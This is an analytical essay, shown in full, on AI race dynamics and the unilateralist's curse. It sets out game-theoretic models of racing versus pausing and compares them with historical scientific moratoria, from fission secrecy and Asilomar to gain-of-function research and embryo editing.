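Developers can also influence one another through their actions. *Rational Groupthink* (2014) models people who receive private evidence over time and watch each other's actions. Each person reasonably treats the others' choices as evidence, so all of them can end up agreeing on the wrong action. If the first few developers hold back, the rest may conclude that those developers have seen a danger, but if the first few go ahead, a doubter may decide that the doubts are mistaken. In AI, developers seem more likely to be swayed toward going ahead, because outsiders can see a released model, while a company that decides against a training run may never mention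 it.

Mixed motives nearly always make this problem worse. If the revenue and prestige developers would gain from a successful system, or wishful thinking about them, add 0.5 to each developer's estimate, the chance that at least one of five carries out the act worth −1 rises from 57.8% to 84.2%. The chance that a majority approves it rises from 3.1% to 17.5%. If the added amount were larger than the harm, each voter would be wrong more often than right, so a bigger group would make a majority vote less reliable.

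Sharing evidence won't fix this, since a company can know the exact risk and still want the money. Rivalry adds another motive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that in its model of a race, a catastrophe that would hit every player equally has no effect on each player's choice between waiting and deploying, however bad it is.

Private interests can also make people cautious, as when a manager fears a lawsuit or a government fears being blamed. A moderate bias towards caution reduces the curse but doesn't cancel it. If all five actors judged the act to be 0.5 worse than it is, the chance that somebody goes ahead would still be 29.2%, nearly twice that of a single unbiased judge.

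The principle of conformity could help powerful groups collude. Bostrom and his co-authors raised this worry in 2013 with the example of a cartel of mafia bosses that any one of them could break up by leaving. The public is better off if each boss trusts his own judgement and leaves. AI companies that learn to defer to one another on safety might also find it easier to agree on prices or resist regulation. This is a good reason to include outsiders in the decision, but not for each company to decide alone.

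The number of developers may also grow. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that the spread of AI systems that can help with AI research would let more actors do frontier work and make a coordinated pause harder. In the model, going from five independent actors to ten raises the chance of a harmful act from 57.8% to 82.2%. Developers are also self-selected. Someone who thinks superintelligence is too dangerous to build will rarely found a company to build it, so the companies able to act are already more optimistic than experts as a whole, and a vote among those companies alone would reflect that optimism.

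The calculations so far assume a single decision, but developers decide again for each new model. Suppose five actors reconsider the same act every year, with entirely new errors each time. The chance that at least one of them has carried it out reaches 82.2% after two years and 92.5% after three. If they keep making the same errors, the chance stays at 57.8%. Real developers are somewhere in between, because they get new evidence but keep much of their general outlook.

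Voting again can also correct a wrongful block. A good act that needs all five to agree has a 57.8% chance of failing in one vote but a 19.4% chance of failing in all three of three votes, if the judgements are new each time. Developers can learn between decisions, too. A failure that does limited damage, such as the attack on Hugging Face, might lower everyone's estimates before a worse one happens.

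Learning is less reassuring if the danger doesn't pass after one success, because the most optimistic actor could then misjudge the risk at each new stage of development. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that catastrophe could happen at many stages, including long after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most mental work as well as people. Attempts to misuse such a system might fail for years and then succeed because the technology or the people in charge had changed.

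Finally, the model assumes that an act is worth the same whoever carries it out. Rabbits would have overrun Australia whoever released them, but an AI system's safety depends partly on its builder. A developer that thinks a danger is unlikely has less reason to guard against it, so underestimating the danger may lead it both to go ahead and to build a more dangerous system. In that case the act does more harm than one would expect from the average estimate, even if it happens no more often.

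But a careful builder might do less harm than a careless one. Each developer can then tell itself that it is the careful one, though they can't all be right. A developer may even agree that the world would be better off if nobody built the system, and still go ahead because it expects someone worse to build it first. That decision rests on a prediction about rivals rather than a mistake about the value of the act, so the unilateralist's curse doesn't explain it.

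## Does "someone else will build it" justify building it?

The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that people who argue that someone else will build a dangerous AI system if they don't may mean DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI or, especially, China.

People who argue that "someone else will build it" may mean that stopping would change nothing, that a careful builder can replace a careless one, or that a careful leader can raise the standards of the rest. Each claim needs different evidence, and all three are open to the objection that every new entrant also speeds up the race.

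### Would stopping change nothing?

A developer that stops changes nothing only if its rivals would build an equally dangerous system just as soon. Suppose five developers work independently, each with the same chance of succeeding in any month, and the first success takes a year on average. If one drops out and the others keep their pace, the average wait rises to 15 months. The others would probably speed up, since they could hire its engineers, rent its computing power and win its customers, so the delay would be shorter than three months. To show that there would be no delay, a developer needs evidence that its rivals' money, staff and urgency don't depend on whether it takes part.

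The leading companies can hardly justify building dangerous AI by saying that someone else will build it. In his November essay, Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", which suggests that a leader's rivals would progress more slowly if it dropped out.

Even if someone else would certainly build the same thing, that might not excuse the builder. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A colleague offers him a job developing them, and if George refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it. Accepting looks right if only the results matter. Williams objected that this reasoning treats George as no more responsible for his own acts than for the other chemist's.

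George's excuse is also better than a developer's. There is only one job, so he keeps the zealot out by taking it, but a company that starts building frontier AI does not stop its rivals from building it too.

### Does a careful builder displace a careless one?

A careful developer can displace a careless rival only by making the rival's system less likely to be the one that matters. Suppose a careless developer working alone would run a 20% risk of catastrophe. A careful developer, with a 10% risk, enters and has an even chance of finishing first. If only the first system matters, the average risk falls to 15%. But if competition makes both developers hurry and adds five percentage points to each one's risk, the average returns to 20%, and the careful developer's entry has not reduced the risk.

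If the loser finishes its system anyway, the combined risk from both systems is 28%, compared with 20% from the careless developer's alone. Amodei responds that carefully built systems are likely to be among the best defences against careless ones. That may be true, but in this example the careful developer's system would have to cut its rival's risk from 20% to about 11% to offset the risk it added.

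Evidence that a careful developer would displace less careful ones would have to cover how much safer it is, how much it speeds up other developers, and what happens to the rivals it beats. A good safety record helps show only how much safer the developer is.

### The "Race to the Top"

Amodei argues that a leading company can raise everyone's standards, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He means showing that responsible practices are possible and using the market to spread them, not building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. Other companies can copy published safety techniques, and open analyses of risk can improve public oversight.

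His most specific evidence concerns recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

This is plausible for practices that are only a small burden, since companies compete hard for researchers. It is less convincing for a practice that would make a company fall behind in the race, because copying it would hurt a rival more than losing a few recruits would. Amodei doesn't say how many practices spread this way, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. Better evidence would be a burdensome safeguard that rivals adopted after the leader did, where neither a new law nor an accident explains why they adopted it.

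The benefits of the Race to the Top also have to make up for the research time it takes away. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if development goes twice as fast, each generation of systems is current for half as long, so researchers have half as long to learn from it before the next arrives. Amodei acknowledges that a leader can do more to raise its competitors' standards but also pushes them to move faster. He thinks Anthropic's record validates the strategy as a whole, but the record can't show that by itself, because it would have to be compared with a world in which Anthropic never existed.

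### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c − s* wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by cutting safety. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

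A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at *1 − e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *n* teams compete and none knows anyone's capability, even its own, the probability of disaster is

*1 − μ/(en)*

or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. The risk rises with the number of teams because of how each one weighs its own recklessness. Cutting safety a little improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But its own system can cause a disaster only if it wins, which happens less often in a crowded race.

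The table gives the probability of disaster when *μ* is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When no team knows its own or any other team's capability, adding a third team raises the risk from zero to 33%. This happens even if the newcomer is no more careless than the others, because its entry leads all three to take less care over safety. With five teams under the same conditions, reducing enmity (*e*) to 0.5 lowers the risk from 60% to 20%.

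Adding competitors can, in some cases, lower the risk. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a larger field makes a weak team less likely to win. If skill matters a lot (*μ* of 5) and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. A careful company could cite this exception, but it would have to show that its entry leads to a more capable winner and that rivals can't judge one another's progress.

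Learning about rivals can reduce danger as well as increase it. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that teams compete less when they discover they are far apart, but may start cutting corners when they discover they are close.

In all these cases, the teams choose once and somebody builds the system. The model also assumes that, at maximum enmity, a disaster is no worse for a team than a rival's success. Anyone who thinks extinction is much worse than coming second will find that assumption hard to accept.

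### When would a state prefer to pause?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, drops that assumption. It is a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

In their model two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of a catastrophe that ruins both. If a pausing state wins, there is no risk. Four quantities determine what each state should do:

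- The *capability gap*, Δ, is the leading state's head start, with zero meaning parity.
- The *winner's advantage*, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss *1 − W*, so the loser gets nothing when W is 1.
- *Uncertainty*, σ, determines how much a lead matters. When σ is small, even a slight lead nearly decides the race.
- The *cost of catastrophe*, C, is measured against the value of a safe win, so a catastrophe is worth −C.

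If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability *1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))*, where *e* is now the mathematical constant. Racing while the rival pauses has the same effect as adding 0.15 to a state's lead. If the two states are level and σ = 0.1, this raises the racing state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

These are a state's average payoffs at parity, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, for three different costs of catastrophe:

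| What the two states do | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if both paused than if both raced. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and a promise to pause is worthless because each side gains by breaking it even if the other side keeps its promise.

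When C is 3, a state does best to pause if it trusts its rival to pause, and to race if it expects its rival to race. If the rival pauses, the state's payoff is 0.50 for pausing and 0.33 for racing. If the rival races, the payoff is −0.19 for pausing and −0.03 for racing. When C is 10, a state does better to pause even if its rival races.

The two turning points depend on how much the winner gains and on how uncertain the race is:

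| At parity | A mutual pause is stable from | Pausing pays against a racing rival from |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C = 1.59 | C = 8.86 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C = 0.76 | C = 2.16 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C = 0.81 | C = 5.91 |

Greater uncertainty makes pausing easier because cutting corners gives less of an advantage. Pausing is also easier when the winner's advantage is smaller, because losing is less bad.

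Roussel and colleagues call the region below the lower threshold "Preemption", which includes the prisoner's dilemma. The region between the two thresholds is "Trust", where both states want the same outcome but doubt alone can prevent it. The region above the upper threshold is "Safe Harmony", where both states pause whatever they expect of each other. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the Trust region runs from 1.59 to 8.86.

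The fourth world, "Subversion", arises only when one state is well ahead. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a lead of 0.2 gives the leader an 88% chance of winning if both states pause. If only the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its own chance from 12% to 38% by racing. When C is between about 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader's caution isn't enough to prevent racing in this case, so the laggard also has to be persuaded to pause.

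It isn't obvious how large C is in reality. With W = 1, C reaches the upper threshold when the gap between losing safely and catastrophe is 8.86 times the gap between winning and losing safely. Many people would consider human extinction much worse than that. But a government that regards its rival's victory as nearly as bad as extinction would put C close to zero.

### What the model leaves out

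The 15% risk matters as much as C. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38% to 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. The surveys didn't cover how much of that danger comes from racing, but in the model all of it does. If racing gave the same speed boost but carried a 5% risk, the thresholds of 1.59 and 8.86 would rise to 6.8 and 32.

Pausing also has an unusual meaning in this model, where it amounts to developing superintelligence carefully. One of the two states always wins, so somebody builds superintelligence even when both pause, and it is then perfectly safe. A moratorium would stop both states from building it.

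A stop in which neither state builds anything is harder to sustain. Suppose each state values that outcome at 0.5 and a state that races alone is certain to win. With W = 1, the lower threshold rises from 1.59 to 2.33.

The upper threshold disappears. If one state stops permanently, its rival wins and imposes the 15% risk anyway. If the first state races, it faces the same risk but gains an even chance of winning. Racing is therefore better by 0.425 however large C is, which resembles the result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In the original model, pausing alone can be the better choice only because the state that pauses may still win safely, which is the displacement claim again.

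The figure of 0.425 rests on the assumption that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If one state's withdrawal let the other slow down enough to cut the risk from 15% to 10%, stopping alone would be the better choice once C exceeded 8.5. So the answer, like the three claims for building, depends on how much each entrant speeds up the others.

The model has only two players and one round. Roussel and colleagues expect extra players to shrink the range in which a moratorium makes sense. With more rounds, a state could respond to what its rival did, which might help or hurt.

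### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). In a passage that *Against racing to AGI* quotes, he wrote that superintelligence will give a "decisive economic and military advantage" and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". The strongest version of the argument is that an authoritarian state with such an advantage could permanently dominate everyone else. If that state is going to race anyway, a democracy that abstains will lose the race and still face much the same danger of an accident.

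Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, don't advocate racing, but they work out when it would be rational. Each of two countries chooses a normal pace or a faster, riskier one. Arriving first is worth *A* and second *B*. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a probability *x* of arriving first, and if either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*. Accelerating is the best choice whatever the rival does as long as

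*(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c*

Suppose first place is worth 10 more than second, and a country that holds back while the other accelerates has a 20% chance of winning. Both will accelerate unless the shared harm from doing so is above 3. Above 3, each would hold back only if it trusted the other to do the same, as in the model of Roussel and colleagues.

The two models differ on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. Abraham and colleagues find that the country should always accelerate, because in their model both countries suffer the full harm as soon as either accelerates, even if the slower one wins. In the other model, a cautious winner avoids the catastrophe. Which model is more realistic depends on whether a safe system would protect the world from a reckless rival's system, which nobody knows yet.

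Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds, any of which might produce artificial general intelligence. Suppose the gain from accelerating exceeds its cost by 2. If each round has a 5% chance of success, the normal pace has to bring only 0.11 more in ordinary benefits per round than accelerating would for cooperation to hold. If the chance is 50%, it has to bring 2 more. Cooperation therefore gets harder as artificial general intelligence seems closer, which is a reason to reach an agreement early. However, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, suggests that existential risks that accumulate could create conditions for cooperation.

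### Does racing make rivals race?

*Against racing to AGI* starts from a prisoner's dilemma and revises its payoffs. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival gets 0. The paper lowers the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because racing increases several dangers, including misuse and nuclear instability, and leaves less time for safety work and legislation. It also lowers the lone racer's payoff to 3 because a small technical lead may not bring lasting dominance. A rival could steal the model or sabotage the data centre, and a very rapid advance might leave no government in control of the result.

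With these numbers, a state whose rival doesn't race gets 3 whether or not it races, so it neither gains nor loses by racing. A slightly larger prize would bring back the prisoner's dilemma, and the numbers only illustrate an order of preference. The doubts about lasting dominance are a good reason to question Aschenbrenner's conclusion, but they don't refute it.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premise that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, but use it to argue against racing. If states put survival first, they argue, a race raises the risk of war between great powers. It would also make loss of control more likely and undermine the liberal democracy it is supposed to protect. This is a stronger reply than doubting the military advantage, because the more decisive the advantage is, the more reason a losing state has to attack before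 its rival obtains it. The argument leaves open what a democracy should do if its rival has already decided to race.

*Against racing to AGI* denies that any rival is certain to race, so it takes no position on what to do about one that is. A state that races because it believes others will persuades them that they must race too, which can make the belief true. The paper, from July 2025, cites research that found no public evidence that China was racing towards artificial general intelligence. Later that year, as Roussel and colleagues note, Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. This makes the reassuring evidence from early 2025 look weaker, although one company's plan doesn't amount to a national race.

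### Would they stop if the others did?

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would join. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* to introduce a model of two firms that must decide when to stop advancing.

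If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where the extra profit from advancing no longer justifies the extra risk. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster is certain. A firm will also keep racing if it thinks its rival is likely to be the kind that never stops. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race until disaster. Faster detection can backfire at these intermediate levels, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

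Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals increases the danger, which seems to contradict this, but the teams in their model choose once and can't respond to what they learn. A developer has a reason to hurry if it knows a rival is close behind, and a reason to stop if it sees that rival stop. An agreement would depend more on knowing whether rivals have stopped than on knowing how close they are.

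Trust wouldn't be enough if the firms underestimated the risk or had too little of their own to lose. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents another model, in which two firms can adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities outrun safety. When the risk is low, the firms only race. When it is high, pacing is stable and an all-out race isn't. In between, either can happen. Pacing becomes harder if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

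The firms in this model care only about profit. Suppose that racing together at full speed would raise each firm's profits by 10% a year, and that safety research advances half as fast as capabilities do in that race. If the risk of disaster is constant once capabilities outrun safety, both firms would do better by racing than by pacing as long as that risk is below about 5% a year. Below that level, they would reject a pacing agreement even if each trusted the other completely. Executives who also cared about everyone else's lives would accept an agreement at a much lower risk.

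A good test of whether "someone else will build it" is a developer's real reason is therefore to ask if it would stop if everyone else did. In January Amodei said he would prefer a world in which everyone stopped. In November he called stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, citing the danger from authoritarian states, AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely. The last two would be reasons to build even if every rival had stopped, so they need a separate defence. A developer that would stop if its rivals did can help by stating in advance what evidence would convince it that they had stopped.

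## What happened when scientists paused other dangerous research?

Early in 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked a rival laboratory in Paris to keep its results secret. The physicists there refused, partly because they didn't believe everyone else would keep to such a pact. Scientists have tried to hold back dangerous work several times since, and have sometimes succeeded. These attempts are the closest thing there is to evidence on whether AI developers could stop together, although most of the experiments threatened far fewer people than a superintelligence would.

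### Fission secrecy, 1939–40

In January 1939 Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, heard that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough new neutrons, they could split further nuclei, and the resulting *chain reaction* might power a reactor or a bomb. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart (1976), describes how only two groups were testing whether the split released neutrons. Szilard and Enrico Fermi were working at Columbia University, where one group was based, and Frédéric Joliot led the other in Paris.

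Szilard wanted to keep Nazi Germany from learning the results. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a remote possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalled saying that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. But in the letter that Weart describes, he said only that physicists should perhaps take steps to prevent publication, and that a cable might follow. No cable came for weeks, and Fermi wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard without mentioning secrecy. The French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they published the news that fission releases neutrons.

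The Columbia group had found the same thing and had just sent its papers to the *Physical Review*. Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold them back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority, and the journal delayed printing. At the end of March Szilard's friends cabled Paris with a plan. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would not print them. The laboratories would exchange copies privately.

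The plan quickly gained support. Two leading British physicists backed it, a group in Washington promised to withhold its future results, and Niels Bohr agreed, though he doubted anyone could keep the secret. Joliot replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because he mistakenly believed the American press had already reported the result. The press had reported a different kind of neutron, too scarce to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard told Joliot that this result was harmless, but Joliot answered that he would publish anyway.

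His group had several reasons. The French believed in open science, thought reactors were much closer than bombs, and needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for reactor research. They expected copies sent around four countries to reach Germany. They also doubted a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks they would have taken it more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

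Columbia then published too, so the secrecy lasted about three weeks. On 22 April the French reported between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Their paper led scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps the Soviet Union, to alert their governments.

A second attempt in 1940 did better because the war had changed people's minds. Szilard held back his own reactor calculations and persuaded a few colleagues to withhold papers. He asked the American government's uranium committee for help, but an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves. In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards plutonium without seeing its importance, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journals to send papers on fission to a committee he chaired before printing them.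 The journals agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published on fission, well over a year before the United States entered the war.

The secrecy may have made a difference. Fermi and a student had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor, and Columbia kept their measurement secret. German physicists measured the absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never got enough of.

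But the physicists had only stopped publishing. They continued the research, and the government took over both the work and the secrecy and built the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

### The Trinity test, 1945

Work on the atomic bomb continued after physicists thought of a way it might kill everyone. In 1942 Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic explosion could set fire to the air. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, so a hot enough explosion might start a reaction that spread through the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, went to Michigan to discuss it with his superior, Arthur Compton.

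Compton later said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. He also reportedly set a limit on the acceptable risk, but accounts differ. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives three in a million, while Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives one in three million, nine times lower. The world then had about 2.3 billion people, so the higher figure would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

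Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, said that igniting the air was impossible and that the writer who published Compton's estimate of the odds in 1959 had misunderstood Compton.

The physics supports Bethe, because the fire can spread only if burning air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy by radiation, and air is so transparent that the radiation escapes. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a classified report, LA-602. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they made a deliberately pessimistic estimate based on the size of the nuclei. Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature they considered. At the most extreme temperatures, losses were only about 1.6 times gains, but no bomb then planned could heat the air that much. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), accelerator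 experiments in the 1950s showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the three had assumed.

The report is dated 1946, so it can't have reassured anyone before the test, at least in its final form. Häggström writes as if it came before the test, and uses its call for further work as evidence that those in charge didn't know the test was safe. Bethe told Horgan that the matter was "absolutely clear" beforehand. CNM's *The History of New Mexico*, a college textbook, says the question was still unsettled in the autumn of 1944, and that Bethe then calculated that the test would not ignite the air. The physicists therefore probably had good grounds for going ahead before the written proof was finished.

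The way they decided is harder to defend. A few scientists and officials decided for everyone on Earth, and wartime secrecy prevented outsiders from checking their work. According to Bethe, even Compton never saw the calculations. Expert calculations about bombs can also be badly wrong. In 1954 American designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in the fuel.

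Bethe could compare two rates of energy flow and show that one was always larger. AI developers cannot calculate a similar limit on what a new system could do, because nobody has a theory of machine intelligence that would allow it.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, where it would multiply. They hoped to make drugs such as insulin this way, but feared they might create diseases that could spread from laboratory workers to the public (Center for Genetics and Society, *Money and murder*). Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, also describes fears of altering human evolution and irreversibly damaging the environment.

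Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning some of the riskiest work himself. At a summer school in Sicily in 1971 he described his research on combining a monkey tumour virus with DNA from another virus. About eighty people then sat up until midnight drinking beer and arguing about the hazards, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

In July 1974 Berg and other prominent biologists published a letter asking for a *moratorium* (a stop until certain conditions are met) on two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. They did not ask scientists to stop a third kind, which used ordinary animal DNA, but wrote that it should "not be undertaken lightly", according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025).

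Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. No law enforced it. The letter's signatories included James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, and Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the basic method of gene cloning. A young biologist who ignored the moratorium would have been defying the people who reviewed papers and grant applications. The letter also asked for little and promised a conference at which scientists would reconsider the moratorium.

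That conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. Time's *DOOMSDAY* counted 134 scientists, a handful of lawyers and 18 reporters. The participants agreed to replace most of the moratorium, which had lasted seven months, with safety rules that became stricter as the danger rose. The riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and the most dangerous would remain off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into rules for everyone it funded. It relaxed them over the following years as the feared diseases failed to appear.

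*The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) credits the Asilomar conference with opening an exceptional era in public discussion of science policy. Critics said the discussion should have come first. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The people who might have caught a new disease had no vote at Asilomar, and the organisers had left biological weapons and the ethics of altering humans off the agenda.

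In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents to study them. After months of hearings, the panel let the work resume with somewhat stricter safeguards than the NIH required. Laypeople had examined a technical risk and reached a moderate conclusion, which weakens the argument that only experts could have handled the decision.

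It is also not certain that everyone obeyed the moratorium. In 1977 biologists in San Francisco who were trying to clone the insulin gene used a bacterial DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet approved. They destroyed the results and started again, but the public learned of it only months later. The Soviet Union had meanwhile begun a secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. Both cases show how easily a breach of the moratorium could have gone unnoticed, although neither shows that one occurred.

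### Gain-of-function research since 2012

*Gain-of-function* research gives an organism new abilities, and people worry about the kind that makes a virus deadlier or more contagious. In 2011 two teams, in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, reported altering bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. About 40 researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, and later extended the pause to a year. The researchers themselves then ended the pause, except in countries that had not yet set rules for the work, even though an escaped virus could have started a pandemic.

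In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals. It also asked scientists who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted 10 of them.

This pause was effective only where the government controlled the money. A laboratory that depended on federal grants could hardly ignore it, but a scientist with private or foreign funding could. Officials also had to decide which experiments counted. In 2016 the NIH concluded that the pause did not cover an NIH-funded project on altered bat coronaviruses that involved a laboratory in Wuhan. Critics have attacked that judgement since the covid pandemic, whatever the origin of the virus.

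The pause ended in December 2017, when a panel of government officials began to review the most dangerous proposals before the NIH could fund them. A moratorium might lead to this sort of advance permission, but outsiders could not judge how well it worked. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first years, and the government didn't publish its members' names or its deliberations.

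In May 2025 President Trump imposed wider restrictions, which went beyond the three viruses covered in 2014. His executive order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and suspended it in the United States until officials had written a new policy. He also told agencies to bar violators from federal life-science grants for up to five years. In July the NIH suspended dozens of projects, but officials missed the order's 120-day deadline for the policy that was supposed to define dangerous research. A broad pause without a clear definition also stops useful work, including work on treatments, and leaves researchers unable to show that theirs should continue.

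### Editing heritable genes

Changes to the DNA of a human embryo can pass to the resulting person's descendants. A technique called CRISPR made gene editing cheap and fairly precise. *Trust in Science* (2017) observes that scientists then followed the same steps as in the 1970s, holding informal talks, publishing a call for restraint and then holding a conference. The conference, held in Washington in December 2015, concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed to it. Many countries already prohibited starting such pregnancies.

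In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. Doctors already had safe ways to keep a father's HIV from infecting his child, so the girls faced the risk of unintended edits for very little benefit. Neither the girls nor any children they may have could have consented.

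The usual controls didn't stop him. Chinese investigators said he had raised the money himself, so no funder could have halted the work by withdrawing a grant. He worked in secret, and several American scientists who knew or suspected what he was planning did not warn anyone publicly. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China later made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime.

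The consensus survived even though his experiment violated it. Scientists around the world condemned him, and no further births from edited embryos had come to light by the end of 2025. If others had raced to copy him, that would have been much stronger evidence that such norms are worthless than his experiment alone.

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, called for a global moratorium of perhaps five years. Each government would separately promise to allow no such pregnancies during that time, and could later permit one only after public notice and debate. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter with Berg, disagreed because he thought the word "moratorium" suggested rigid rules that would be hard to change as the science improved. Governments never adopted the proposal.

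In May 2025 two professional societies and a trade group for gene and cell therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium. Their members sell or develop treatments that edit the cells of existing patients, and another scandal over gene-edited babies could damage that business. Other companies want to edit embryos. Preventive, an American start-up, raised about $30 million in 2025, and its reported backers include Sam Altman. It says it won't attempt a pregnancy unless research shows the method is safe, but it will be judging its own product, as AI developers do.

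### Mirror life

Many biological molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves. Proteins in all known organisms use left-handed building blocks, while DNA uses right-handed sugars. A *mirror bacterium* would reverse both. Chemists can already make some mirror molecules, which are useful in drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but nobody has built a living mirror cell.

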